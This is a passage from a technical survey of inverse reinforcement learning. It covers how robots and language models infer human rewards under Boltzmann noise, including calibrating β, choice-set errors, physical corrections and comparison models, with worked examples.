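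In the user study, ten people physically corrected a robot arm on three tasks. When the robot treated successive corrections as connected, Double Metropolis-Hastings had the lowest error in the weights and lost the least reward (p < 0.001 against each alternative). This is stronger evidence than consistency because the researchers knew the intended weights. However, participants first watched the ideal motion, so they may have been trying to reproduce it instead of weighing the features themselves. Their errors may differ from those of people who choose their own route.

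### Working through Q-values

The action form of the Boltzmann model avoids the integral over trajectories, because its normaliser is only a sum over the actions available in each state. The slow part is finding the Q-values. ValueWalk, the 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues, saves time by sampling them instead of planning for every candidate reward. The table compares ValueWalk with Ramachandran and Amir's method in seconds per effective sample (a sample adjusted for overlap with earlier ones).

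| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Original method with a better sampler | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| Original method | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original method and 24 times as fast as the version with the better sampler. It still took 2 to 19 hours on larger problems, which were simulated control tasks. When actions are continuous, the sum over actions becomes an integral again. Bajgar and colleagues approximate it with uniform samples, but this becomes impractical when actions have many dimensions, as with a seven-joint arm.

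*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling with a faster approximation called QVIRL. A neural network learns a Gaussian distribution over Q-values, and a formula converts it into an approximate distribution over rewards. A 90% credible interval should contain the true reward of a state 90% of the time. On 100 random grids, QVIRL's intervals did so 90.1% of the time and ValueWalk's 88.8%. The figure was only 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier method that is overconfident because it keeps a single estimate of the Q-values.

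QVIRL can also learn from raw images. It scored 19.7 in the video game Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no posterior over rewards. The simulated experts on the grids and in the video games followed the Boltzmann formula, so good calibration there doesn't guarantee good calibration with people.

### Checking a result by resampling

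*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) identifies generating a representative set of alternatives as a key challenge. A practitioner who relies on sampled trajectories can check whether the conclusion depends on the sample:

1. Draw ten new sets of alternatives of the same size, and add the demonstrations to each set.
2. Infer the reward from each set, and plan the route the robot would take.
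3. If the routes differ in a way that matters, triple the size of the sets and try again.
4. Once the routes agree, repeat the test with a different sampler, such as one that searches for high-reward trajectories under each candidate reward.
5. Simulate demonstrations from known rewards, and check that the method recovers them.

Small sets often fail because they miss a rare but important alternative. If 5% of the sampler's draws take the wide route, 60% of sets of ten will miss it, compared with 0.6% of sets of 100. If the sampler never takes the wide route, larger sets won't help, and only the fourth step can reveal the problem. The fifth step needs simulated demonstrations from a sampler that finds the wide route, or the simulation will leave out the same trajectories as the inference.

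## Setting the level of noise

Most of the coffee table calculations so far have used β = 0.1 without giving a reason for that number. Demonstrations alone can't supply one. When the reward is linear, the exponent in the Boltzmann model is

β R(ξ; θ) = βa × clearance(ξ) − βb × length(ξ)

so the likelihood contains only the products βa and βb. Someone with weights (2, 1) and β = 0.1 takes each trajectory exactly as often as someone with weights (20, 10) and β = 0.01.

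In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) describe the same ambiguity in two-player games, where an observer can't distinguish a very rational player with little at stake from an erratic player with a lot at stake. They remove the ambiguity by fixing the length of the weight vector. If they fix the wrong length, their estimate of the noise is wrong by the same factor, but the estimated weights are still in the right proportions.

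A learner that is given β can also infer the scale of the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for a given β, the action form of the Boltzmann model determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. Doubling the reward is generally neither kind of change, so the learner can distinguish rewards of (2, 1) from rewards of (4, 2).

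### When β matters

If the learner does not restrict θ and maximises the likelihood, its choice of β has no effect on the robot's route. Doubling β halves the estimated weights, which leaves the best trajectory unchanged. This is true for any number of demonstrations.

The choice of β starts to matter once something else fixes the scale of θ, as when the learner considers only the careful and the hurried rewards, or only weight vectors of length one. Under a looser prior, such as one that favours small weights, β affects how quickly the demonstrations outweigh the prior, but this effect fades as the data grow.

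β also matters when the robot combines several kinds of feedback. Suppose a person's demonstrations have β = 0.05 and their choices between pairs of trajectories have β = 0.5, but the robot assumes 0.1 for both. The demonstrations then imply weights half their true size, and the comparisons imply weights five times their true size. No single θ fits both, and the robot relies too much on the demonstrations and too little on the comparisons.

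Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used some other fixed value for every kind of feedback. The effect of setting β to 1 depends on the choice of units. With the same weights, β = 1 gives the careful person a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² of taking the direct trajectory if distances are in centimetres, but 25% if they are in metres.

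### Fitting β to behaviour under a known reward

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues ask people to act on a reward that the robot already knows:

1. Tell the person the reward, and let them practise.
2. Record their behaviour under that reward, and repeat with several other rewards.
3. Choose the β that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.
4. Keep that β when inferring rewards that the robot doesn't know.

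For n recorded trajectories under one known reward R, the third step maximises

β Σ R(ξᵢ) − n log Σ exp(β R(ξ′))

Suppose the robot's designers tell someone that each centimetre of clearance is worth two centimetres of path, which is the careful reward. In 20 trips, the person takes the wide trajectory 14 times, the middle one 5 times and the direct one once. The losses of reward are 0, 20 and 50, so the average loss is (5 × 20 + 50)/20, or 7.5. At the best β, the model's expected loss equals this average:

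(20e^(−20β) + 50e^(−50β)) / (1 + e^(−20β) + e^(−50β)) = 7.5

The solution is β ≈ 0.052, with a standard error of about 0.017, so 20 trips give only a rough estimate. The fitted model predicts 14.0 wide, 4.9 middle and 1.0 direct trips. The invented counts fit these predictions unusually well. With real data, comparing predicted and observed counts is an easy way to test whether errors follow the Boltzmann formula.

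| β | Log likelihood of the 20 trips |
|---|---|
| 0 | −22.0 |
| 0.026 | −16.4 |
| 0.052 | −14.9 |
| 0.104 | −18.1 |
| 0.52 | −78.0 |

Doubling β lowers the log likelihood more than halving β does. As β decreases towards zero, the log likelihood can't fall below −22, its value for random choice, but it falls without limit as β increases.

Calibration relies on people acting on a reward that isn't their own, and on β staying the same when they return to their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition may be hard to meet in some settings. They suggest that a learner could instead fit β to ordinary behaviour by averaging over the unknown reward, though the prior then has to set that reward's scale.

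### Why overestimating β does more harm

The same person now makes a single trip, and the robot must decide between the careful and hurried rewards, starting from even odds. The person is careful, with β = 0.052. The table shows the robot's belief in the careful reward under three assumptions about β.

| Assumed β | After a wide trip (70% of trips) | After a middle trip (25%) | After a direct trip (5%) |
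|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58% | 50% | 41% |
| 0.052 | 81% | 41% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 6% | 0.006% |

If β is set too high, the robot becomes at least 94% sure of the wrong reward on three trips in ten, whereas if β is too low, it learns slowly but always stays close to even odds. Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this for the Boltzmann model. If a person's choice earns less reward than the best option, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × shortfall), so the penalty a mistake places on the true reward grows exponentially with the assumed β.

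The simulations used a 10 by 10 grid of coloured tiles. The reward gave each of four colours a value, and the robot considered 1,000 candidate reward vectors, all of length one. It fitted β to five responses under each of four known rewards, then inferred a new reward from five more responses. Regret was the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot missed. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than β = 1 and did about as well as the true value. When the true β was above 1, using β = 1 hardly increased regret.

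Setting β too low increased the squared error in the reward weights. A lower β spreads the posterior over more directions, which shortens the average weight vector, but a shorter vector can still give the best route the highest reward.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, whose behaviour doesn't follow a Boltzmann model of the true reward for any β. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or attended mainly to the most intense moments. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 when the robot used an exact model of the biases, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting didn't help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Their best β varied considerably from one reward to another, so a value fitted under known rewards didn't transfer to other rewards.

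### A proposition that needs its normaliser

Even if a person never makes mistakes, a robot that underestimates β can assign the highest likelihood to a wrong reward. Ghosal and colleagues state a proposition to the contrary, that when the person is optimal, the true reward has the maximum likelihood whatever β the robot assumes. Their proof compares exponentiated rewards for the chosen option but omits the normaliser, and the proposition doesn't hold once the normaliser is included, because it differs between rewards.

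Take weight vectors of length one, as in their simulations. The careful weights become (0.894, 0.447), and a perfect demonstrator with these weights always takes the wide trajectory. At β = 0.1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.894) + e^(−2.236)) = 0.66

The weights (1, 0), which ignore length altogether, give it a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−2) + e^(−4)) = 0.87

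Ten perfect trips therefore favour the wrong reward by about 15 to 1, and more perfect trips would raise those odds. The robot's model predicts errors that the person doesn't make, so the robot infers that the wide trajectory must be far better than the others. The mistake is harmless on this table, because both rewards make the wide trajectory best, but on the earlier cluttered table the robot would take a long detour that the person would refuse.

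The proposition does hold at β = 0, where all rewards are equally likely, and in the limit of infinite β, where all rewards that make the wide trajectory uniquely best are equally likely. In between, a low β makes inference worse even with a perfect demonstrator. The advice to err on the low side therefore rests on the simulations and the exponential penalty for slips, both of which concern people who make mistakes.

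### A theorem that makes β irrelevant

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove what looks like the opposite result. A learner that uses the action form with the wrong β still infers a reward that ranks every pair of policies correctly. The reason lies in the log odds between two actions:

log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = β [Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, a′)]

If the true β is 0.05 and the learner assumes 0.1, the learner infers differences in Q-value that are half their true size. Halving the reward produces exactly these differences and doesn't change which of two policies is better. An error in β therefore doesn't change the ranking of policies, even if β differs from one reward to another, but other errors in the model can.

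The theorem applies to a learner that knows the exact probability of every action in every state, which would take unlimited data. It also requires some candidate reward to reproduce those probabilities. Skalse and Abate extend the result to restricted sets of rewards but keep this requirement. Ghosal and colleagues' robot had five responses to learn from and could not halve the reward, because all its candidate rewards had length one. The theorem also does not cover the perfect demonstrator, who never takes a bad action, because the Boltzmann model gives every action some probability.

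The two results are compatible in practice. A designer can skip calibrating the noise level if demonstrations are plentiful and of one kind, the size of the weights is unrestricted, and the robot only needs to choose the right route. Calibration is worth the effort when there are only a handful of demonstrations, the scale of the weights is fixed, or the feedback is mixed.

### When a comparison tells more than a demonstration

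The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. In a demonstration, a person chooses among all possible trajectories, while in a comparison they choose between two. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the robot more information only when the person was highly rational. Comparisons were more informative for noisier people, even when β was the same for both types of feedback.

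The coffee table example shows why. Suppose the choice set contains the direct trajectory, the wide one and ten near-identical middle ones, and the robot again starts out considering "careful" and "hurried" equally likely. The table lists the expected information in bits, where one bit would be enough to determine which is correct.

| β | One demonstration | One comparison of direct and wide |
|---|---|---|
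| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A noisy demonstrator usually ends up on one of the ten middle trajectories, which reveal little about their preferences. The comparison removes those options, but it addresses only one question. If the robot also didn't know how much the person minds a tilted cup, it couldn't find out from a comparison between two upright trajectories, whereas a demonstration by a very rational person could settle both questions at once.

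A robot that chooses its own questions needs β both to pick the question and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations, and assuming β = 1 for every kind of feedback hurt mainly because the robot asked the wrong questions. In another, demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback and the assumed β was too high for every kind, which hurt mainly because the robot misinterpreted the answers.

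Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by advancing the grid six steps per second and letting the marker keep sliding if the person didn't press a key. For each reward, the robot fitted β to the data from the other four rewards. Compared with β = 1, the fitted value gave better results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot chose its own questions (p = 0.0001), but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

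The error bars, and probably the p-values, treat the 35 trials as independent. Five trials from one person are likely to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than these values suggest. The study still shows that calibration can work with real errors, at least when the interface makes one kind of feedback much harder than another.

### Noise that depends on the state

A single β implies that people are equally reliable everywhere, but someone may carry a cup steadily across open space and clumsily behind a laptop. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* replaces the constant with a function of the state:

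P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) r(s; θ))

The sum is over the states s on the trajectory, and r(s; θ) is the reward for each state. Both β(s) and r(s; θ) are weighted sums of the same features. Swapping the two sets of weights leaves every product β(s)r(s; θ) unchanged, so we can't tell from one person's behaviour which set describes their preferences and which describes their reliability. The paper solves this by observing several people who share a reward but differ in where they are reliable.

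The formula has another problem. Suppose every step costs 1, and β is 1 in the open and 0.1 behind the laptop. A five-step route in the open has an exponent of −5, while a five-step route behind the laptop has an exponent of −0.5. The model predicts that the person will go behind the laptop 90 times as often, as if they were drawn to the places where they are clumsy. The action form avoids this if β(s) multiplies the Q-values:

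π(a | s) ∝ exp(β(s) Q\*(s, a))

Here a low β(s) makes the person's choices in that state more random without making the state more attractive.

The only reported test of the state-dependent model used simulated behaviour on a small grid, and the method recovered the weights that had generated the behaviour. The paper proposes experiments with recordings of people playing a cooperative cooking game, but its author did not complete them.

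Better evidence comes from imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring a reward. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimates how skilled each demonstrator is, either overall or state by state. Letting skill vary by state did not improve results in three of its four experiments, including those with human data. It mattered in the fourth, where simulated demonstrators had different strengths across several skills. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) applies the idea of differing skill to reward inference, modelling a mixed set of demonstrations as the work of several people instead of averaging over them.

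Noise can also depend on the context of a question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a linear reward together with a rationality coefficient of the form

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

where x is the context, ψ₀ and ψ are known functions, and γ is a vector of unknown weights. The first term has a fixed coefficient of one, which pins down the scale that would otherwise be ambiguous. The likelihood is still not concave in θ and γ together, so a search for the best values may stop at a local optimum.

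### Indifference or inattention

A person may be reliable about some features and careless about others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature fᵢ its own coefficient:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(ξ))

If the clearance from the laptop varies widely across someone's demonstrations, either they don't care about the clearance (θᵢ = 0) or they weren't paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0). The product βᵢθᵢ is zero in both cases, so the robot can't tell them apart from more demonstrations of the same kind and has to ask the person.

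Merker and colleagues' method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators who either optimise the feature or ignore it. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the neglected feature, for example by saying it is uncertain about distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it assigns that feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

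In simulations with a seven-joint arm carrying coffee, people neglected one or two of four features in ten initial demonstrations, then provided as many as five more. Targeted requests generally led to faster recovery of the reward than requests about random features. When people neglected only one feature, the exception was height above the table, because trajectories that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

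Twelve people then guided a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they received either no guidance, a view of the robot's current behaviour, or an explanation naming the neglected feature. The measure was the change in the true reward of the trajectories the robot would choose, on a scale from the worst available to the best.

| Request | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
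| Robot shows its behaviour | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature, but the fit ignores this | −0.017 |

The difference between naming the feature and each of the other two requests was significant (p < 0.001), but only the fit after this explanation used separate coefficients. When Merker and colleagues used separate coefficients for all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the gain therefore came from the likelihood. The explanation still matters because it is evidence that the person attended to the named feature. Explanations did not significantly reduce people's workload, and people preferred them no more often than seeing the robot's behaviour.

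The study leaves partly open whether the method can tell indifference from inattention. The researchers told participants to care about all four features, so none of them was indifferent, and the robot always named the correct feature. Testing this would require some participants who really don't mind how close the cup comes to the laptop.

### Discounting answers that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison used to train a language model's reward. If an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2, the likelihood is

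P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(1) − r(2)])), with β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

D is another language model's estimate of the probability that the preference reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The researchers tune the threshold t and the steepness k on held-out data. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a preference with D = 0.2 has β = 0.95, and one with D = 0.9 has β = 0.018.

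Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer, with D = 0.9, and one chooses the correct answer, with D = 0.2. With a constant β of 1, maximum likelihood gives the biased answer a reward 1.1 higher. With the adjusted coefficients, it gives the correct answer a reward about 3.7 higher, because the three biased votes have very little weight.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. They created the annotations themselves, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger dataset, with about 29,000 cases, a language model trained with the adjusted β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and 1.8% after training with β = 1. Other constant values did no better than 1, as expected from the scale ambiguity, since changing a constant β mainly rescales the reward.

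The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with training at β = 1. For the four types it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. Much of the useful information may therefore come from the judge rather than the annotators. A comparison with a reward trained only on the judge's verdicts would show how much the annotations add, but the reported baselines include only constant and random values of β. Real annotators would be a harder test, because the researchers would not know in advance which preferences were mistaken.

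### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone new to the coffee table may try all three trajectories before settling on one. Their early trips are poor evidence of what they want, even if they always act sensibly on what they know so far. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model this person with a constant β and a changing estimate of the reward:

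P(trajectory c on trip t) ∝ exp(β R̂ₜ(c))

R̂ₜ is the person's belief about the rewards at trip t. The model assumes that the total error in these beliefs over T trips grows more slowly than T, for example in proportion to √T, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

Like the economists, the observer estimates rewards from choice frequencies. It takes the logarithm of each trajectory's observed frequency, subtracts the average of the logarithms and divides by β. If the person has taken the wide trajectory 60 times, the middle one 30 times and the direct one 10 times, and β = 0.1, the estimated rewards are 8.3, 1.4 and −9.6.

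Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person's total error grows like √T and no option becomes vanishingly rare, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, like √(T log T). The observer's average error therefore also shrinks towards zero. The bound is weaker when the person almost never takes some option, because the observer then has little evidence about how bad that option is. The bound assumes that the observer knows β. An error in β would rescale all the estimated differences, as it does for a person who has finished learning.

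They also study the case where the observer knows only that a learner's average shortfall from the best option vanishes over time. No method can then recover the full reward because, as with a perfect demonstrator, someone who always takes the wide trajectory might be indifferent between all three. The observer can still learn which option to choose by copying the learner's latest choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is then at most one unit more than the learner's.

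These results are theoretical, with no simulations or experiments with people. Applying them would require evidence about how fast people's beliefs improve, since an observer who sees only the choices can't easily tell early exploration from a low β.

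## Choice sets, corrections and comparisons

When the robot sees the cup travel along the middle trajectory, the right conclusion depends on what else the person could have done. The Boltzmann formula doesn't supply those alternatives, so somebody has to list them. Jeon and colleagues turn this into a recipe that they call reward-rational choice. The designer first specifies the choice set C, the options open to the person. A grounding function ψ then maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories, because the reward function can't score a button press or a sentence directly. The Boltzmann model does the rest:

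P(c | θ, C) = exp(β E[R(ψ(c); θ)]) / Σ exp(β E[R(ψ(c′); θ)])

The sum runs over the options c′ in C, and E[…] is the average reward over the trajectories that an option could stand for.

### A demonstration, a comparison and a stop

In demonstrations and comparisons, the options are already trajectories. The options for a stop command are pressing the button and leaving the robot alone, and each has to be mapped to a trajectory. Leaving the robot alone maps to the trajectory it had planned. Pressing the button maps to a trajectory in which the robot follows its plan up to that moment and then stays still for the remaining time.

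Suppose the robot is carrying the cup along the direct trajectory, and the person stops it after 20 cm, with the cup still 30 cm from the laptop. Under the reward used so far, nearly everyone would stop the robot, because a stationary cup adds no length to the trajectory. The robot would therefore learn almost nothing from a stop. Adding a bonus of 100 for delivering the coffee fixes this and leaves the earlier results unchanged, because all three complete trajectories earn the bonus. The careful person now gets 40 by stopping the robot and 20 by letting it continue, while the hurried person gets −12.5 and 2.5 respectively.

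The table uses β = 0.1 and even prior odds.

| What the person did | Options | Probability if careful | Probability if hurried | Belief in the careful reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated the middle trajectory | Direct, middle, wide | 0.12 | 0.35 | 25% |
| Preferred middle to direct | Direct, middle | 0.95 | 0.38 | 72% |
| Stopped the robot on the direct trajectory | Stop, continue | 0.88 | 0.18 | 83% |

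The first two rows concern the same trajectory but support different conclusions about the person's reward. A careful demonstrator would probably have gone wide, but someone comparing two displayed trajectories could not choose that route. If the person was watching and could reach the button, not pressing it is also evidence and would lower the probability of the careful reward to 13%.

The same approach also covers less obvious behaviour. Jeon and colleagues ground the instruction "Avoid the rug" in all the trajectories that stay off the rug, with equal probability. Treating an instruction as a choice among possible instructions also explains why a robot told not to go into the water shouldn't simply stand still, because someone who wanted that would have asked for it. They ground a punishment in the trajectory the person had expected instead. The kind of feedback can also be a choice,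 since a person who hits the stop button has decided against nudging the robot's arm.

If people never err, each of these choices implies only that the chosen trajectory earns at least as much reward as the alternative. Larian and colleagues show that, under this assumption, unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward more than unlimited feedback of any other single kind, because comparisons can rank any two trajectories. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed it down most, since each one rules out many alternatives.

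### When the robot has the wrong list

When a robot asks for a comparison, it displays the options itself, but when it learns from a demonstration, it has to assume which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

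Freedman and colleagues sort a robot's errors about a person's options by how the robot's list differs from the person's true list, and by whether the best option across both lists was open to the person. They leave out cases where the person picks something that isn't on the robot's list, since the robot would notice that at once. In their simulations, robots inferred rewards on grids with lava and a goal, with 24 pairs of lists per class of error. The simulated person always picked the best option on their own list. Regret is how much less reward the robot earns than it would have earned using the person's true list, so it can be negative.

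| Class | The robot's list | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Lacks some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Has extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Lacks some and has extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Has extra options, including the best | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Lacks some and has extra ones, including the best | No | 2.059 |

A1 and A2 are opposite errors. If a careful person takes the wide trajectory, the robot's belief in the careful reward is 89% when its list has only the direct and wide trajectories, and 92% when it has all three. Using the long list when the short one is correct therefore raises the robot's confidence by exactly as much as the opposite error lowers it. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when the person would pick the same option from either list and each pair of lists is as likely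 as its reverse. This protects robots only on average, and a designer who always lists too few options makes A1 errors without any A2 errors to offset them.

Errors in the B classes are more serious. Suppose a cable that the robot can't see blocks the wide route. The careful person takes the middle trajectory, the better of the two that remain. The robot should use the second row of the earlier table and reach 72%, but it uses the first row and reaches 25%. This is a B2 error, like the one with the peanuts.

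In a B3 error, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose the cable leaves the person only the direct trajectory and a 99 cm one that grazes the laptop with 2 cm of clearance. The robot's list omits the grazing trajectory but still includes the direct, middle and wide ones. The careful person takes the direct trajectory because it keeps the cup further from the laptop. This choice would raise the robot's belief in the careful reward to 61% if it used the true list, but with its own list the belief drops to 1%. The recording would not reveal the error, because a hurried person would also choose the direct trajectory.

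Such reversals were rare in the simulations. The median regret was zero in every class, including B3, and the worst B3 case, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of that class's mean. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, which makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. But a long list doesn't prevent B2 errors, and it may contain many near-copies, which distort the normaliser. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot also considered other paths, and its regret was 0.67 despite the longer list.

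### Corrections: reward and effort together

A person who pushes a moving robot arm starts from the robot's trajectory, and changing it takes effort. Losey and colleagues, extending work that Bajcsy and others published in 2017, therefore combine reward and distance in one likelihood. With β written out, it is

P(ξₕ | ξᵣ, θ) = exp(β R(ξₕ; θ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²) / Z(θ, ξᵣ)

Here ξᵣ is the robot's planned trajectory and ξₕ is the one the person intends. The robot computes ξₕ by bending its plan smoothly in the direction of the push while keeping both ends fixed. A harder push bends the plan further, so squared distance can represent effort.

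The reward term assumes that people judge the whole trajectory their push would produce. The penalty assumes that they would rather push less, and that the same deviation takes everyone the same effort. The penalty measures deviation from the robot's own plan, which the robot already has, so the robot doesn't have to find the best trajectory for each θ, as it would with a distance likelihood.

Suppose the robot is on the direct trajectory and the person pushes it onto the middle one. With β = 0.1, λ = 0.005 per square centimetre and distance measured beside the laptop, the effort penalty is 2 for moving the robot to the middle trajectory and 8 for moving it to the wide one. A careful person moves it to the middle trajectory 72% of the time, leaves it alone 27% of the time and almost never pushes it to the wide one. A hurried person leaves it alone 92% of the time and moves it to the middle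 trajectory 8% of the time. The push raises the belief in the careful reward from 50% to 90%, whereas the same trajectory given as a demonstration would lower it to 25%. Larian and colleagues use a simpler model of corrections, with two options and no effort term. Their model raises the belief to 72%, the same as a comparison would, because it ignores the effort of pushing the robot.

Computing Z takes too long while someone is holding the arm. Losey and colleagues approximate it near the robot's plan, which gives

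P(ξₕ | ξᵣ, θ) ≈ exp(β [R(ξₕ; θ) − R(ξᵣ; θ)] − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²)

The effort penalty doesn't contain θ, so it has no influence on the most probable weights. With a Gaussian prior centred on the current estimate, the robot updates its weights by a simple rule:

new θ = old θ + α [f(ξₕ) − f(ξᵣ)]

The vector f contains the features and α is a step size. In the example, the push adds 20 cm of clearance and 10 cm of length. With α = 0.02, the hurried weights (0.25, 1) become (0.65, 0.8), and the middle trajectory becomes the best.

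The effort penalty drops out only because of the approximation. Suppose that shifting the path sideways raises the reward by g per centimetre. The exact likelihood is then a normal distribution of pushes centred on βg/2λ, which is 10g centimetres in the example. A push of 20 cm implies g = 2, but a designer who doubled λ would infer g = 4 from the same push. Under the approximation, for any push in the rewarding direction, the likelihood increases with g without limit, so the prior alone determines how far the weights move. This is an acceptable limitation for a robot that must respond within a fraction of a second, but the size of its update shouldn't be read as measuring how strongly the person feels.

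Losey and colleagues assume that each push concerns one feature. They scale all features to the same range and update only the one that changed most, so that the robot doesn't learn from accidental changes such as a tilted cup. Their model also treats successive pushes as independent given θ, an assumption that *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops. In its example, a person guides robot arms that must carry a bag past cabinets without squashing it, and one push may make sense only together with the next.

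The moment at which someone intervenes is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn each correction into many small comparisons. After the push, they assume that the corrected movement is better than the planned one at each of 30 matched points. Before it, they assume that the robot's movement was getting steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next. Every such pair has the likelihood

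P(a preferred to b) = Φ([V(a) − V(b)] / σ)

where V is a learned value, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the noise level.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint arm as it picked up and placed objects. Pairs from after the push were especially good for inferring the person's goal, while pairs from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds in preliminary tests, compared with 1.18 seconds. A model that combined both did well on both tasks, including for people who weren't in the training data. They haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot. Their likelihood also leaves out effort, so it can't distinguish someone who is content with a movement from someone who thinks a push isn't worth the effort.

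### Comparisons between similar and dissimilar options

Distance can also affect how reliably people compare two trajectories. Suppose a careful person compares the middle trajectory with one that has the same clearance but is 2 cm longer. The choice is easy because the longer trajectory has no advantage. The choice is harder if the alternative is 42 cm longer but has 20 cm more clearance, because the person has to weigh length against clearance. Both alternatives are worse than the middle trajectory by 2 units of reward, so the Boltzmann model gives the same probability of choosing the middle trajectory in each case.

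In the moderate utility model of He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, the probability depends on the difference in value divided by a distance between the options:

P(x preferred to y) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / d(x, y))

Here u is the value of an option, d is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and F is any increasing function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t). In the table, F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−3t)) and d is the distance between the features in centimetres.

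| Alternative to the middle trajectory | Reward lost | Distance | Middle preferred, Boltzmann with β = 0.1 | Middle preferred, moderate utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm longer | 2 | 2 | 55% | 95% |
| 42 cm longer, 20 cm more clearance | 2 | 46.5 | 55% | 53% |

To explain the 95%, a learner using the Boltzmann model would have to set the weight on length to 15 instead of 1. LESS wouldn't help, because with only two options both are equally crowded and the correction cancels.

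The model implies a testable condition on choices among three options. Suppose people usually prefer x to y and y to z. The value difference between x and z is the sum of the other two value differences, while the distance between x and z is at most the sum of the other two distances. The ratio of value difference to distance for x and z is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios, so people must prefer x to z at least as often as they prefer the favoured option in the less decisive of the other two comparisons. He and Natenzon prove that this condition, with a refinement for ties, is all that the model implies. Under the Boltzmann model, the preference for x over z must be at least as frequent as the preference in the more decisive comparison, a stricter condition that *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) calls strong stochastic transitivity.

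In the invented comparisons of Paris descriptions, the winning rates (55% for romance over art, 68% for art over food and 60% for romance over food) fail the strict condition but pass the moderate one, so some choice of u and d fits them exactly. But these rates came from disagreement between people, not from difficulty in comparing the options. A good fit to pooled data therefore doesn't show that distance makes comparisons hard for any one person.

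No published method for learning rewards appears to use the full model with an explicit distance. Existing methods do cover the special case where d is the same for every pair, since F can then be the Boltzmann formula or the normal curve that Wang and Fitzgerald use. Adding a distance would be easy because d doesn't depend on θ, so the learner can compute it once per pair. But the designer would have to choose the metric and deal with very small differences. The example predicts that people will choose the shorter path 95% of the time even when the other is only one millimetre longer, a difference hardly anyone could see. Adding 5 cm to the distance between any two distinct options keeps the triangle inequality and brings that figure down to 51%.

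### Total reward or regret

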